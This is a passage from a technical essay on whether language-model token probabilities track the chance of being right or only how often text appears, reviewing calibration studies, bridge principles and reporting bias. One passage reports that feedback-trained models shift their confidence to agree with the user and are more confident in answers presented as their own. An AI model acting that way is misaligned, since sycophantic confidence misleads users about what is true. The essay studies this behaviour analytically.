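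The reward also need not measure truth. Suppose a base model gives equal probability to the replies "Canberra" and "The capital of Australia is Canberra", and a reward model trained on people's preferences scores them 0.2 and 0.5 because raters preferred full sentences. With $\beta = 0.1$, the odds of the full sentence become $e^3$, or about 20 to 1. The token "The" then has a probability of 0.95 at the start of the reply, although both replies make the same claim.

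The formula describes the best possible result of training. Real training runs stop before reaching it and change all replies through shared parameters, so the formula is a guide to the direction of the effect but not its exact size.

### Calibration before and after fine-tuning

The best-known comparison is in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI tested GPT-4 on part of MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, before and after fine-tuning, and plotted the probability on each of the letters A to D against how often that letter was right. The pretrained model's plot lay close to the diagonal. After fine-tuning, the plot lay well away from it, and the expected calibration error had risen from 0.7% to 7.4%. GPT-4's answers nevertheless became more truthful. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the pretrained model was only slightly better than its predecessor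 GPT-3.5, but it improved greatly after the same fine-tuning. The comparison covers all of the fine-tuning at once, so it cannot show which stage made the probabilities less reliable.

Kadavath and colleagues had already seen something similar in 2022, when they briefly tested versions of their models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback and found that they looked badly miscalibrated. A single temperature of 2.5 largely fixed the problem on three different tests. Earlier work at Anthropic had found that reward-trained models scored much like a base model run at a lower temperature on measures of gender bias. Kadavath and colleagues warned that heavier reward training might distort the probabilities in ways that changing the temperature could not correct.

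The formula suggests why one temperature can do so much. Suppose again that each question has two answers and that the expected rewards equal the base model's calibrated probabilities. With $\beta = 1/3$, the results are:

| Base probability, and share right | After reward training | After raising the temperature to 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| 0.95 | 0.996 | 0.91 |

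Reward training multiplied the gap between the two logits by roughly 2 to 2.5 in each row, and dividing the gap by 2.5 nearly reverses this. The correction is least accurate where the base model was most confident. It also assumes that the reward depends only on correctness. A bonus for full sentences would change the logits in a way unrelated to the original gap.

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations and found that many of the fine-tuned models were miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident. They measured semantic confidence, so differences in wording can't explain the result. A model that always gives the same answer to a question has a semantic confidence of 1, and its calibration error is the share of questions it gets wrong, which is the largest error an overconfident model with the same accuracy can have. A fine-tuned model that answers 95% of a test correctly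 can be overconfident by at most 5 percentage points on average, so an easy test will make it look well calibrated.

Nakkiran and colleagues also compared three models: the base model Mistral-7B, a version that other developers had fine-tuned on example replies, and that version after further training with direct preference optimization. This last method aims at the same optimum as the formula above. The preference-tuned model was significantly miscalibrated. The other two, both trained with cross-entropy loss, were better calibrated, as the theory predicts. This is closer to a controlled experiment than the GPT-4 comparison, although it covers only one family of models.

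*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports a test in the other direction, starting from Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small model whose training had ended with reinforcement learning. It trains separate copies on the same data from seven tasks, one on example replies, one by direct preference optimization, and one by group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning that samples several replies to each question and rewards each relative to the group's average. Training on examples restored good calibration. Reinforcement learning narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy only by raising accuracy, and confidence did not become a better guide to whether a reply was correct. On trivia and school mathematics, the examples were the model's own correct solutions, so restoring calibration there did not require a better model to imitate.

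Training on examples doesn't always preserve calibration. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites a 2023 analysis that identified instruction tuning and machine-written training data as the main causes of miscalibration. Cross-entropy loss fits the model to the replies the developers selected. If the model fits a small set of them too closely, it can become overconfident on new questions, as the large image classifiers tested by Guo and colleagues did on new images.

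Some researchers use base models to correct the confidence of fine-tuned ones. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) finds the questions on which the two models choose the same answer, then picks the temperature that brings the fine-tuned model's confidence on them closest to the base model's. The method needs no answer key. It reduced the expected calibration error of a Llama-3.1-8B model, fine-tuned on examples and then preferences, from 25.2% to 5.4% on medical exam questions. The base model can come from another company. With Google's Gemma-3-12B as the reference, the error of OpenAI's GPT-4o fell from 21.2% to 7.0%.

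The method leaves out questions on which the base and fine-tuned models disagree, since the base model's confidence then belongs to a different answer. *SupportCal* (2026) found that this discards useful information. Putting some of these questions back can improve calibration, though the benefit shrinks as the number put back approaches the total. All of these repairs depend on base models usually being better calibrated than fine-tuned ones, and on fine-tuning doing no more than stretching the probabilities on most questions.

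*Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) found the opposite pattern in Qwen3 models. The fine-tuned versions had lower calibration error than the base versions at every size and on all three measures of confidence, and they were also better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Higher accuracy may explain some of this, because a more accurate model has less room to be overconfident. The prompts could matter too, since Kadavath and colleagues found that base models were better calibrated after five solved examples. Either way, reward training removes the reason to expect good calibration, but it does not guarantee poor calibration. If the penalty is strong or the base model was underconfident, the fine-tuned model could be better calibrated.

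### Rewards for checkable answers

Much recent reward training uses problems whose answers a program can check. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B this way on mathematics problems. They tracked its confidence on AIME24, a set of 30 hard competition problems, sampling eight solutions to each. During training, average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and its variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001, so the model was becoming almost equally confident in all its answers.

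Accuracy also improved, which alone can lower the ordinary calibration error. Ma and colleagues therefore also measured a version that counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy, and this error rose from 0.312 to 0.362. The model had already gone through its developer's fine-tuning and was badly overconfident at the start, so the experiment shows that reward training worsened existing overconfidence.

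The link between these confidence figures and token probabilities is less clear. Ma and colleagues define token-based confidence as the product of all the token probabilities in a reply. For a written solution of several hundred tokens, that product would normally be far below 0.88, so the averages were probably calculated some other way. They are good evidence that confidence grew, but weaker evidence about the probability of any particular token.

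Ma and colleagues also offer a proof that, without a penalty or some other pressure towards variety, every optimal model puts all its probability on a single correct solution. This is too strong, because splitting the probability between two correct solutions earns the same expected reward as choosing one. To maximise expected reward, the model only has to put no probability on wrong answers. When it can't tell which answer is right, as with the coin, it has to put all its probability on the answer most likely to be right. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) notes that in practice the probability often does collapse onto one output, but this must come partly from how training proceeds and not from the reward alone.

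*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) found a similar collapse when models had to stand in for members of a population. Fine-tuned models kept producing the same output when asked repeatedly for one person's response, even after changes to the temperature and the prompt. The same models were accurate when asked to describe the distribution of responses instead, which cut the error against human survey data by more than half. A comparison with base models showed that fine-tuning had made the sampling failure worse.

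This fits the view that the probabilities are choices of reply. The model contains information about the population and can report it when that is the task, but the rates at which it picks each response don't reflect that information. The result also shows the limits of correcting the probabilities by raising the temperature. If one output has a probability of 0.99999, doubling the temperature only lowers it to about 0.997.

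### Why step-by-step reasoning makes base models underconfident

Most overconfidence so far has come from reward training, but base models can be underconfident when they write out their reasoning before answering. On both mathematics sets, Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models were calibrated when they had to answer immediately and underconfident when they could reason first.

The reason is how they measure confidence. Suppose a school problem takes eight steps, and the model gets each step right with probability 0.95. A whole solution is right with probability $0.95^8$, or about 0.66. Errors at different steps lead to many different wrong answers. In 50 samples, the right answer turns up about 33 times, and no wrong answer is likely to turn up more than a few times. The most common answer is therefore right on nearly every such problem, but its semantic confidence is only about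 0.66.

Nakkiran and colleagues saw this on GSM8K, a set of school-level math problems. The model's most common answer was almost always correct, but it appeared in well below 100% of the samples. Raising the probability of solutions that end in that answer would reduce the loss, but the model can't easily do this because it can't predict which answer a solution will reach until it has worked through it.

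The figure of 0.66 is exactly right as the chance that one sampled solution is correct, but far too low as the chance that the most common answer is correct. A user who sees a single solution from this model should be 66% confident in it, while a user who collects 50 and takes the most common answer should be nearly certain.

When fine-tuned models reasoned in steps, they were underconfident on GSM8K and overconfident on the competition-level problems. They had little room for overconfidence on GSM8K, the easier set, because their most common answer was usually right. On the competition-level problems, their samples agreed with each other more often than they were right, so the errors can't have been independent slips like those in the example above.

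The probability of the final answer token is a different number again, because it mostly reflects whether the answer agrees with the reasoning just before it. Once a model has written "so 41 apples are left", the token "41" is almost certain to follow "The answer is", whether or not the arithmetic was right. The uncertainty was in the earlier steps, and sampling whole solutions is one way to estimate it.

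Anyone can compute these probabilities for models with public weights, such as the Qwen, Llama and Mistral models in these studies. OpenAI's API has also returned them for some closed models, including GPT-4o, so Wagner and Abend slightly overstate the limitation when they describe them as unavailable for closed models. Where a company withholds them, users can estimate them by sampling, but this works poorly when a model nearly always gives the same reply. If a reply has a probability of 0.98, there is a 36% chance that all 50 of 50 samples will be that reply, so a user who sees 50 identical replies can't tell whether its probability is 0.98 or 0.9999.

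### Calibration failure or category error

Researchers who find that fine-tuned models are overconfident mostly describe this as damage. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) attributes it to the way developers measure success. Most tests give zero for both a wrong answer and "I don't know", so guessing is never worse than abstaining, and training for high scores rewards confident guesses. The paper predicts that standard training will keep harming calibration until developers start to measure it.

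Wagner and Abend reply that what others call a calibration failure is "a category error", because nobody should have expected the two distributions to match. Their example is the question of when a man called Mark Bils was born. One model answers "March 22, 1958". Another gives the same date and adds that it isn't sure. If the goal is a correct answer, each model should give its best guess every time, so both would give this date with probability 1. The difference in their certainty appears in the wording of the reply, where a user can see it, and not in the probability of the date.

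Wagner and Abend apply this to a 2024 study by Gal Yona and colleagues, which compared how decisively models worded their answers with the probabilities of those answers. The study counted wording that was more cautious than the probability as unnecessary hedging. Wagner and Abend think the hedged wording may have expressed the model's confidence more accurately than the probability did. They criticize Kadavath and colleagues, and Kalai and Vempala, on similar grounds, for assuming that a model's generation probabilities ought to be calibrated at all. They think the usual finding of overconfidence supports their account, because a model trained to give its best reply should assign that reply a probability higher than its chance of being right.

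The two sides largely agree about the cause. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026), which treats overconfidence in reasoning models as a practical hazard, also holds that generation probabilities reflect the likelihood of the text, not the chance that the answer is correct, and that rewarding correct answers does not produce calibration. The two sides still disagree about whether a good chatbot's probabilities should be calibrated, given that its training did not target calibration.

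Wagner and Abend argue from accuracy. In the example with 100 questions, a calibrated model that samples its answers is right 52% of the time, and one that always gives its most probable answer is right 60% of the time. But the choice of reply can be a separate step. Wagner and Abend themselves describe predictors that first form a distribution and then apply a rule, such as picking the most probable option. A model that kept its probability of 0.6 and ran at a temperature near zero would also be right 60% of the time, and users could still read off the 0.6. So accuracy does not require the model to put nearly all its probability on one answer, at least when the answer is a single token.

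Choosing a reply in a separate step is harder when replies are longer. The most probable string may not have the most common meaning, because a meaning that can be worded in many ways has its probability divided among those wordings. Wagner and Abend also mention the finding that text chosen for the highest likelihood tends to be poor. A developer who wants good long replies at ordinary temperatures therefore has a reason to build the choice into the probabilities.

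Wagner and Abend's account is weaker on how base models respond to questions. They argue that wording a prompt as a question turns the task into prediction, where the ideal probability of the best answer is 1 even for a model trained only on text. But Nakkiran and colleagues gave base models questions, with five solved examples, and the models stayed calibrated. This is probably because people who write quiz answers usually know them. Their text therefore doesn't show a habit of always guessing the likelier option, and a model that matches it spreads its probability according to its own uncertainty. Wagner and Abend also summarize the studies they criticize as finding language models poorly calibrated in general, whereas Kadavath and colleagues found large base models well calibrated. The category error therefore applies much better to reward-trained models than to question answering in general.

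People who use the probabilities as confidence scores can reply that they often need only a ranking, and that reward training can inflate every probability while leaving the more reliable answers ranked highest. Nguyen (2026), in *Zero-Shot Confidence Estimation for Small LLMs*, tested this on three fine-tuned models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, scoring each reply by the average log-probability of its tokens. When a right and a wrong answer were picked at random, the right one had the higher score 65% to 71% of the time on MMLU-Pro, a hard set of ten-option questions, and 72% to 83% of the time on trivia, compared with 50% for guessing.

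Nguyen compared the token probabilities with small classifiers trained on 1,000 labeled questions to predict from the question alone whether the model would succeed. The classifiers did about as well on MMLU-Pro, at 64% to 68%, but only 51% to 56% on trivia, which they had not been trained on. The token probabilities carried over to trivia because they depend on the model's reply, not on which kinds of question were hard in the training set.

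The intended use is to send a cheap small model's doubtful answers to an expensive large one. On MMLU-Pro, the small models were right on 35.8% of questions on average and the large one on 78.7%. Sending the 40% of questions with the lowest scores to the large model raised accuracy to 55.8%, while sending 40% at random would give about 53.0%. Sending 20% gave 45.3%, against 44.4% at random. The scores contain some information about correctness, but they don't help much in choosing which of these hard questions to send. They should help more on trivia, where the ranking is better.

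Under the formula, one can even say when the original number is recoverable. If the reward is simply the chance $q$ of being right, and the base model was calibrated, the log-odds of the first of two answers after training are

$$\log\frac{q}{1-q} + \frac{2q-1}{\beta}$$

This rises steadily with $q$, so anyone who knew $\beta$ could calculate the 0.60 from the 0.92. So even if the 0.92 is a choice of reply, it can still be used as evidence, much as we can infer a gambler's beliefs from their bets.

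This stops working when the reward depends on other things. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* notes that training on human feedback can make models shift their confidence to agree with the user. It also cites evidence that fine-tuned models are significantly more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as the user's, although the source of an answer doesn't affect whether it is true.

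Suppose a base model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.7 and "Sydney" 0.3, their expected rewards are also 0.7 and 0.3, and $\beta = 0.1$. Reward training raises the probability of "Canberra" to 0.99. If the user has said that the capital is Sydney, and the reward model adds 0.5 for agreeing with the user, training instead lowers it to 0.46. Someone who worked back from 0.46 without knowing about the bonus would conclude that Sydney was more likely to be the capital.

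## Whether token probabilities can be turned into probabilities of claims

In the Canberra example, it was easy to treat the probability of a word as the probability of a claim, because the word determined which claim the text made. But tokens are pieces of text, not claims, and many texts can express the same claim, while one text can express several. The view that token probabilities estimate truth therefore needs a rule for deriving the probabilities of claims from the probabilities of strings.

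### Three rules for reading a degree of belief from "Yes"

Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, look for such a rule. They think it plausible but unproven that language models have degrees of belief, and ask whether a model's output probabilities would reveal them if it did. Their example is the question "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" (David Fincher did direct it.) Suppose a model gives these probabilities to the first token of its reply: "Yes" 0.50, "yes" 0.20, "sure" 0.05, "No" 0.15, "probably" 0.06 and "triangle" 0.04. Keeling and Street consider three rules, which they call bridge principles:

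| Principle | Calculation | Degree of belief | Counted property | Replies it is counted over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 0.50 | 0.50 | The reply is the token "Yes" | All |
| Additive | 0.50 + 0.20 + 0.05 | 0.75 | The reply affirms the claim | All |
| Normalised | 0.75 / (0.75 + 0.15) | 0.83 | The reply affirms the claim | Those that affirm or deny it |

They reject all three. The simple principle depends on an arbitrary choice of token, since "yes" and "sure" affirm the claim just as "Yes" does. A model that began answering in lower case more often would seem to lose confidence in the claim about Fincher.

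The additive principle fixes this but counts "triangle" against the claim. It assigns 0.75 to the claim and 0.15 to its denial, leaving 0.10 assigned to neither.

The normalised principle leaves out "triangle" because the word expresses no attitude to the claim, but it also leaves out "probably", which does. Keeling and Street object that it is inconsistent to include "Yes" and "No" because of what they mean while disregarding the meaning of "probably", "unlikely" and "unsure". These words are hard to include because there are two scales to account for, the probability the model assigns to the word and the confidence the word expresses.

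One could try giving "probably" a weight $w$ between 0 and 1 and averaging:

$$\frac{0.75 + 0.06\,w}{0.96}$$

This is 0.82 for a weight of 0.6 and 0.84 for a weight of 0.9, so the choice of weight hardly matters here. It matters much more when "probably" is a likely answer. If "probably" has a probability of 0.60, the affirmations 0.25 and the denials 0.15, the same two weights give 0.61 and 0.79. Somebody could measure the right weight by finding what fraction of the claims that the model answers with "probably" are true, but they would first have to choose which class of claims to count.

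### Degrees of belief for some models only

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, defend the formula that Keeling and Street reject. They ask a model "Is it the case that p?", add up the probabilities of the replies that assent, and divide by the total probability of replies that assent or dissent. Longer replies such as "I couldn't agree more" count too, but refusals to answer don't.

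They deliberately leave hedges out when defining a model's degree of belief. Otherwise, checking whether a model's claim to be certain fits its degree of belief would be circular, because the wording would have helped define that degree of belief. They suggest reading "I am quite sure that p" as two statements, p itself and a comment on it, and counting only p as assent.

This is a good reason to keep the two apart, but it makes the number unreliable when a model mostly hedges. Suppose a model replies "probably" with probability 0.98, "yes" with 0.019 and "no" with 0.001. The formula gives 0.019/0.020, or 0.95, although the model's usual reply expresses much less confidence.

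The formula also doesn't guarantee that its results obey the rules of probability. If a model is asked separately about a claim and its negation, the formula might give 0.83 for the claim and 0.40 for the negation, which add up to more than 1. Hofweber and colleagues see this as a fault in the model rather than in the definition, and they cite a 1998 theorem by the philosopher James Joyce to show why it is a fault for anyone who aims at truth. For any degrees of belief that break the rules of probability, there are others that obey the rules and have a lower Brier score whatever the facts are. In this example, changing the numbers to 0.715 and 0.285 lowers the total squared error from 0.189 to 0.162 if the claim is true, and from 1.049 to 1.022 if it is false.

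Hofweber and colleagues argue that a belief is a state that is defective if it is false. The internal states of a base model are defective only if they predict text badly, so base models in general have no beliefs, even if they represent the world. Training that rewards truthful answers could give a model beliefs, and so could pretraining on text that developers selected for its truth.

One can calculate the ratio for any model, but it measures belief mainly in fine-tuned models. Reward training can push those models' probabilities far from the chance of being right, as in the earlier example, where it raised 0.60 to 0.92. Base models don't have this distortion, but on this account their 0.83 isn't the strength of any belief.

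Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, doubt that anyone can find stable beliefs in a model's outputs alone, and would look for a representation of truth inside the network. They set four standards for it, each of which it can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- Accuracy: it is mostly right on settled questions where the model ought to know the answer.
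- Coherence: it respects logic and probability, and rewording a sentence without changing its meaning leaves it the same.
- Uniformity: it works in the same way for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- Use: the model relies on it in working out what to write.

The first three are also reasonable tests for a number calculated from the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". The fourth is harder to apply because the probability of "Yes" is the output of the computation and can't show what the model relied on to produce it.

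There is some evidence that the answers of capable models reflect something stable. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) infers a hidden degree of belief about each case from many of a model's responses, and uses it to predict the model's other responses. A single question asking for a probability recovered over 90% of this predictive performance for the best models, but much less for weak ones. But this result is about stated confidence, a number that the model writes out, and it doesn't show that the probability of "Yes" would do as well.

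### Wordings that compete for probability

*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) describes a related problem that GPT-2 and GPT-3 have with open-answer questions. The probabilities of all possible strings add up to 1, so different wordings of a right answer take probability from one another. Asked for the most populous nation in North America, GPT-3 gave "USA" a higher probability than "Canada". When the researchers replaced "USA" with "U.S. of A.", GPT-3 gave "Canada" the higher probability, because few people write "U.S. of A."

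Their remedy is to divide each answer's probability after the question by its probability after a neutral lead-in, such as "the answer is:". In an invented example, "Canada" has a probability of 0.02 after the question and 0.004 after the lead-in, while "U.S. of A." has 0.001 and 0.00001. The question makes "Canada" 5 times as likely and "U.S. of A." 100 times as likely, so the rare wording now ranks first.

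With the largest GPT-3 model, this raised accuracy from 61.0% to 66.7% on a set of common-sense questions. It lowered accuracy from 73.5% to 63.3% on a set of easy science questions, where the right answers were often stock phrases that are likely even without the question.

To test whether competition between wordings was the cause, Holtzman and colleagues reversed the order of some questions. After "The bar closed because", GPT-3 gave "it was 3 AM" a log-probability of about −16 and "it was 3:30AM" about −20. If the logarithms are natural, the first was about 55 times as probable, although the two reasons are equally good. When the researchers put each reason first, the log-probability of "the bar closed" was about −12 both times, because they were scoring a single string with no rival wording.

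The remedy improves the choice between options, but it doesn't give the probability that a claim is true. It gives a ratio that measures how much the question raises a string's probability, and that ratio can be 100, which is too large to be a probability.

A more direct method is to add up the probabilities of wordings that mean the same thing. Nakkiran and colleagues do this with a function that sorts answers into classes by meaning, and they found that base models were well calibrated on those classes. So splitting probability among wordings is no obstacle in principle, as long as people agree on which wordings are equivalent.

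Replies don't always correspond to a single claim. Wagner and Abend ask how to classify a reply such as "probably heads". Grouping it with "heads" treats a hedge as a flat assertion, but if it has its own class, the probability of "heads" falls whenever the model expresses uncertainty more often. They add that realistic replies often describe several events at once.

Replies also differ in how specific they are. Asked when Fight Club came out, a model might reply "October 1999" with probability 0.4, "1999" with 0.3 and "2000" with 0.3. The first two replies differ in meaning, so sorting strictly by meaning gives three classes and makes 0.4 the highest confidence. But both imply that the film came out in 1999, which suggests 0.7 for that claim. For the claim that it came out in October 1999, the replies only support a range from 0.4 to 0.7, because "1999" leaves the month open. One can handle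 such cases by sorting the replies separately for each claim, according to whether they imply it. No single grouping then works for all claims, so one has to specify a claim before estimating its probability from the model's probabilities.

### Asking the same thing in other words

Keeling and Street also object that different wordings of the same question, such as "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed ...", can produce different probabilities, and that choosing one of them as the source of the model's degree of belief would be arbitrary.

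*Mapping from Meaning* (Cox, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proposes averaging over paraphrases with equal weights. If the two questions gave 0.83 and 0.74, the average would be 0.785. But equal weighting is an assumption. If people use the first wording nine times as often, weighting by use gives 0.82. The result therefore still depends on the choice of reference class, which here is a class of questions.

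Cox and colleagues tested how much paraphrasing matters for two versions of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters: the base model and the chat model, which its developers had fine-tuned with human feedback. They took 12 answers to each of 1,000 questions, either all from one wording or two from each of six wordings, and scored how much the answers varied in meaning. They then checked how well this score separated right answers from wrong ones. The figures are the percentage of pairs of a right and a wrong answer in which the wrong one had the higher uncertainty, where guessing would give 50:

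| Model and question set | One wording | Six wordings |
|---|---|---|
| Base, TriviaQA | 87.5 | 88.1 |
| Chat, TriviaQA | 79.2 | 83.6 |
| Base, Natural Questions | 77.8 | 77.9 |
| Chat, Natural Questions | 68.1 | 73.1 |

Paraphrasing helped the chat model by four or five points and the base model hardly at all. Cox and colleagues call this measure calibration, but it depends only on how the answers rank by confidence. Halving every confidence would leave it unchanged, so the study doesn't show whether either model's confidences match the share of answers it gets right.

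They conclude that the base model generalizes well from wording to meaning and that fine-tuning may damage this ability. The first conclusion seems too generous. When they used two wordings with six answers each, differences between the wordings accounted for 34% of the variation in the base model's trivia answers and 38% in the chat model's. By their baseline, the share would be about 17% for a model that ignores wording. The base model's answers therefore also depended on the question's wording, even though averaging over wordings did little to improve the ranking.

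An estimate of truth shouldn't change with the wording, whereas an estimate of text frequency should whenever different kinds of writer use the different wordings. Paraphrasing would therefore be a good test between the two views, but the paraphrases here all read like trivia questions, which probably come from similar sources. A harder test would ask the same question in the style of an encyclopedia and then in the style of a forum post.

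### Reading the probabilities or asking the model

Every bridge principle relies on the model's response to a question. The alternative is to compare the probabilities of the statements themselves. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared these two approaches in six models from the Flan-T5 and GPT-3 families, using tests of linguistic knowledge. In one test, the direct method was to check whether "arrow" was more probable than "interview" after "The archer released the", and the indirect method was to ask the model which of the two words was more likely to come next. Other tests concerned the last word of a sentence and pairs of sentences such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied".

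The direct method nearly always did best. Prompts that looked less like plain text continuation gave results that correlated more weakly with the direct ones. Hu and Levy conclude that a model's string probabilities can contain linguistic knowledge that is missing from its answers to prompts.

Wagner and Abend's example of the keys to the cabinet comes from Hu and Levy's study. Hu and Levy wrote that a perfect model would give the same probabilities whether they were read directly from the model or obtained by asking it a question. Wagner and Abend object that a model asked a question should give the best answer every time.

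The objection applies to part of the study. In the test on last words, Hu and Levy scored each model by the log-probability of the word that the writer had used. A model that put nearly all its probability on its best guess would score badly whenever the writer chose another word, even if it had answered the question perfectly. The objection doesn't explain the results of the tests with two options, where a model only had to give the better option the higher probability, so always giving the best answer would not lower its score. When models did worse on these tests after a question, they had failed to use information that their string probabilities contained.

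A low probability for "Yes" may therefore reflect difficulty with the question rather than doubt about Fincher. The evidence is indirect for claims about the world, because Hu and Levy tested models that are now old on grammar and plausibility rather than facts, and gave them no solved examples.

### Converting token probabilities into event probabilities

A proposal from September 2026 does without questions. Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, start from the fact that a statement can have many good continuations. After "A computer is not an", the words "airplane", "apple" and "animal" are all fine, and none of them can have a high probability because they share it. The researchers therefore convert the token probability $p$ into the probability $\hat p$ of a separate yes-or-no event, that the token is an acceptable continuation:

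$$\frac{\hat p}{1-\hat p} = N \cdot \frac{p}{1-p}$$

Here $N$ is the effective number of plausible continuations, calculated from the entropy of the most probable tokens. If ten tokens have a probability of 0.1 each, $N$ is 10 and each gets a converted probability of 0.53. A token's converted probability is above 0.5 roughly when its original probability is at least $1/N$. Several tokens can have high converted probabilities at once, because these can add up to more than 1.

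In a small model, "airplane" had a probability of 0.0055 after "A computer is not an" and 0.00003 after "A computer is an", with $N$ at about 53 and 61. The formula turns these into about 0.23 and 0.002. (The paper prints 0.58 and 0.001, which do not follow from its formula.)

Richardson and colleagues then tested whether the events fit together logically. For example, exactly one of "A Golden Retriever is a dog" and "A Golden Retriever is not a dog" should be acceptable. They counted how often 12 base models with up to 14 billion parameters satisfied such a constraint better than flipping a coin for each event would. The models did so between 16% and 23% of the time on negation, and between 9% and 32% of the time on constraints like "Paris can't be in both France and Germany".

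Some of these failures may come from the conversion. With acceptability values of 0.23 and 0.002 for the two airplane sentences, the chance that exactly one is acceptable is 0.23, so the model fails, even though the word's value is over a hundred times higher in the right sentence. With the printed 0.58, it passes. Richardson and colleagues report that the results were stable when they varied which tokens count towards $N$, but this doesn't show that an even share is the right standard for acceptability.

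Models can also rank two claims in the wrong order. Every dog is a mammal, so "A Golden Retriever is a mammal" must be at least as probable as "A Golden Retriever is a dog". On statements of this kind, the smallest Gemma 3 model gave the broader claim the higher probability in 65% of cases, and a model more than forty times larger did so in 30%. The conversion can't have caused these errors, because both words follow the same prompt, so it uses the same $N$ for both and keeps them in the same order.

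The larger model's numbers are incoherent as probabilities of claims, but they make sense as frequencies in text. People who describe a Golden Retriever are more likely to write "dog" than "mammal", and a larger model has probably learned this better. Richardson and colleagues count whether a word is acceptable, which lies somewhere between whether it is true and how often people write it. For example, "mammal" is true of a Golden Retriever but is an odd thing to write.

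### What the failure of a rule would refute

Keeling and Street raise strong objections to the idea that a model's output probabilities alone determine a single degree of belief in each claim. Someone has to choose the prompt and decide which replies count as affirming the claim, and different choices give different numbers.

This doesn't rule out the view that token probabilities track the chance of being right, because that view needs only a stated rule whose results match how often claims are true. Suppose a model gives the six probabilities in the Fincher example for each of 100 claims, and 83 of the claims are true. The normalised principle is then calibrated on them, while the additive principle is 8 points too low and the simple principle is 33 points too low. If 75 were true instead, the additive principle would be calibrated. We can therefore choose between the rules by counting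 true claims, even if no argument about the meaning of "probably" settles the choice.

The drawback is that the probability of a claim becomes conditional on the rule as well as on the prompt. This seems tolerable if conditional probability is the basic notion, as Hájek holds. The truth view would have a serious problem if someone had to use the answer key to pick a new rule for each set of claims, because the match with the facts would then come from the key. This doesn't seem necessary for short, direct answers, since the single rule of sorting replies by meaning worked on all the question sets that Nakkiran and colleagues used. For statements that a model merely continues, such as the one about the Golden Retriever, nobody has yet found a rule that works as well.

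## What the probabilities follow when text and truth come apart

Where people write accurately, text frequency and the chance of being right are the same number, so good calibration there can't show which of the two a model estimates. Telling them apart requires cases where text is misleading. Text can mislead even if every sentence in it is true, because people choose what to write about.

### Skewed reporting

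Reporting bias is the gap between how often things happen and how often people write about them. Gordon and Van Durme (2013) measured it in about a trillion words of web text in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*. The word "murdered" appeared 2.8 million times, more than four times as often as "hugged" and 17 times as often as "exhaled". "Won the race" was six times as common as "lost the race", though most races have more losers than winners.

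Their figures for crashes show what it could do to a token probability. The first column of numbers below comes from US statistics for 2006, and the second from counts of phrases such as "car crash" and "plane accident":

| Vehicle | Share of crashes | Share of mentions |
|---|---|---|
| Car | 97.7% | 66.7% |
| Motorcycle | 2.3% | 10.3% |
| Airplane | 0.002% | 23.0% |

If a sentence left only these three options open, a model that matched the text would give the airplane a probability of 0.23, over 10,000 times its share of real crashes. This gap is too large to be explained by the web text also covering other years and countries. Gordon and Van Durme's explanation is that writers leave out what readers can infer and dwell on what interests them.

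In *The World of an Octopus*, Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021) compared language models' color predictions with text frequencies and human judgments. They asked crowdworkers how often each of 521 common objects comes in each of 11 colors. They then counted how often each color word precedes the object's name in Google's collection of scanned books, where "green banana" is more than four times as common as "yellow banana". They tested versions of GPT-2, RoBERTa and ALBERT on sentences such as "Most bananas are". The models were pretrained but not fine-tuned, though RoBERTa and ALBERT learn to fill in missing words instead of predicting the next one. The models' color rankings had an average correlation of 0.63 with the text counts and only 0.40 to 0.43 with the human ratings.

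Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, repeated the test on much larger pretrained models, including GPT-3 and Google's PaLM. The order reversed, but only when the prompt began with solved examples:

| Model | Solved examples | Correlation with human ratings | Correlation with text counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM, 8 billion parameters | 5 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
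| PaLM, 540 billion | 5 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| PaLM, 540 billion | 0 | 0.46 | 0.66 |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 5 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 0 | 0.43 | 0.65 |

For objects with one typical color, the largest PaLM model, given five examples, named the right color 81% of the time, compared with 44% for the text counts.

The largest models may still have been following text rather than the world, because the counts are of pairs such as "green banana", while the prompt was "It is known that most bananas have the color". Somebody who writes those words is stating what is typical and will usually finish with "yellow". A perfect predictor of text would therefore match the human ratings here, not the pair counts. Liu and colleagues raise a similar possibility, that large models have learned how a word like "most" changes which colors follow.

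The wording can't be the whole explanation, because both large models were closer to the pair counts when given the same prompt without examples. The examples probably helped as they do on quizzes, by showing what kind of document this is. If so, the models that did badly were still estimating text frequency, but over the wrong reference class, namely text where people mention a color because it is unusual.

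Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues (2022), in *Event knowledge in large language models*, compared the probabilities that five pretrained models, without fine-tuning, gave to the sentences in 1,215 pairs. In some pairs, one sentence described an impossible event, as in "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher". In others, one sentence described a possible but unlikely event, as in "The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny". The models almost always gave the possible event a higher probability than the impossible one. When both events were possible, they gave the likely one the higher probability less consistently, though still well above chance.

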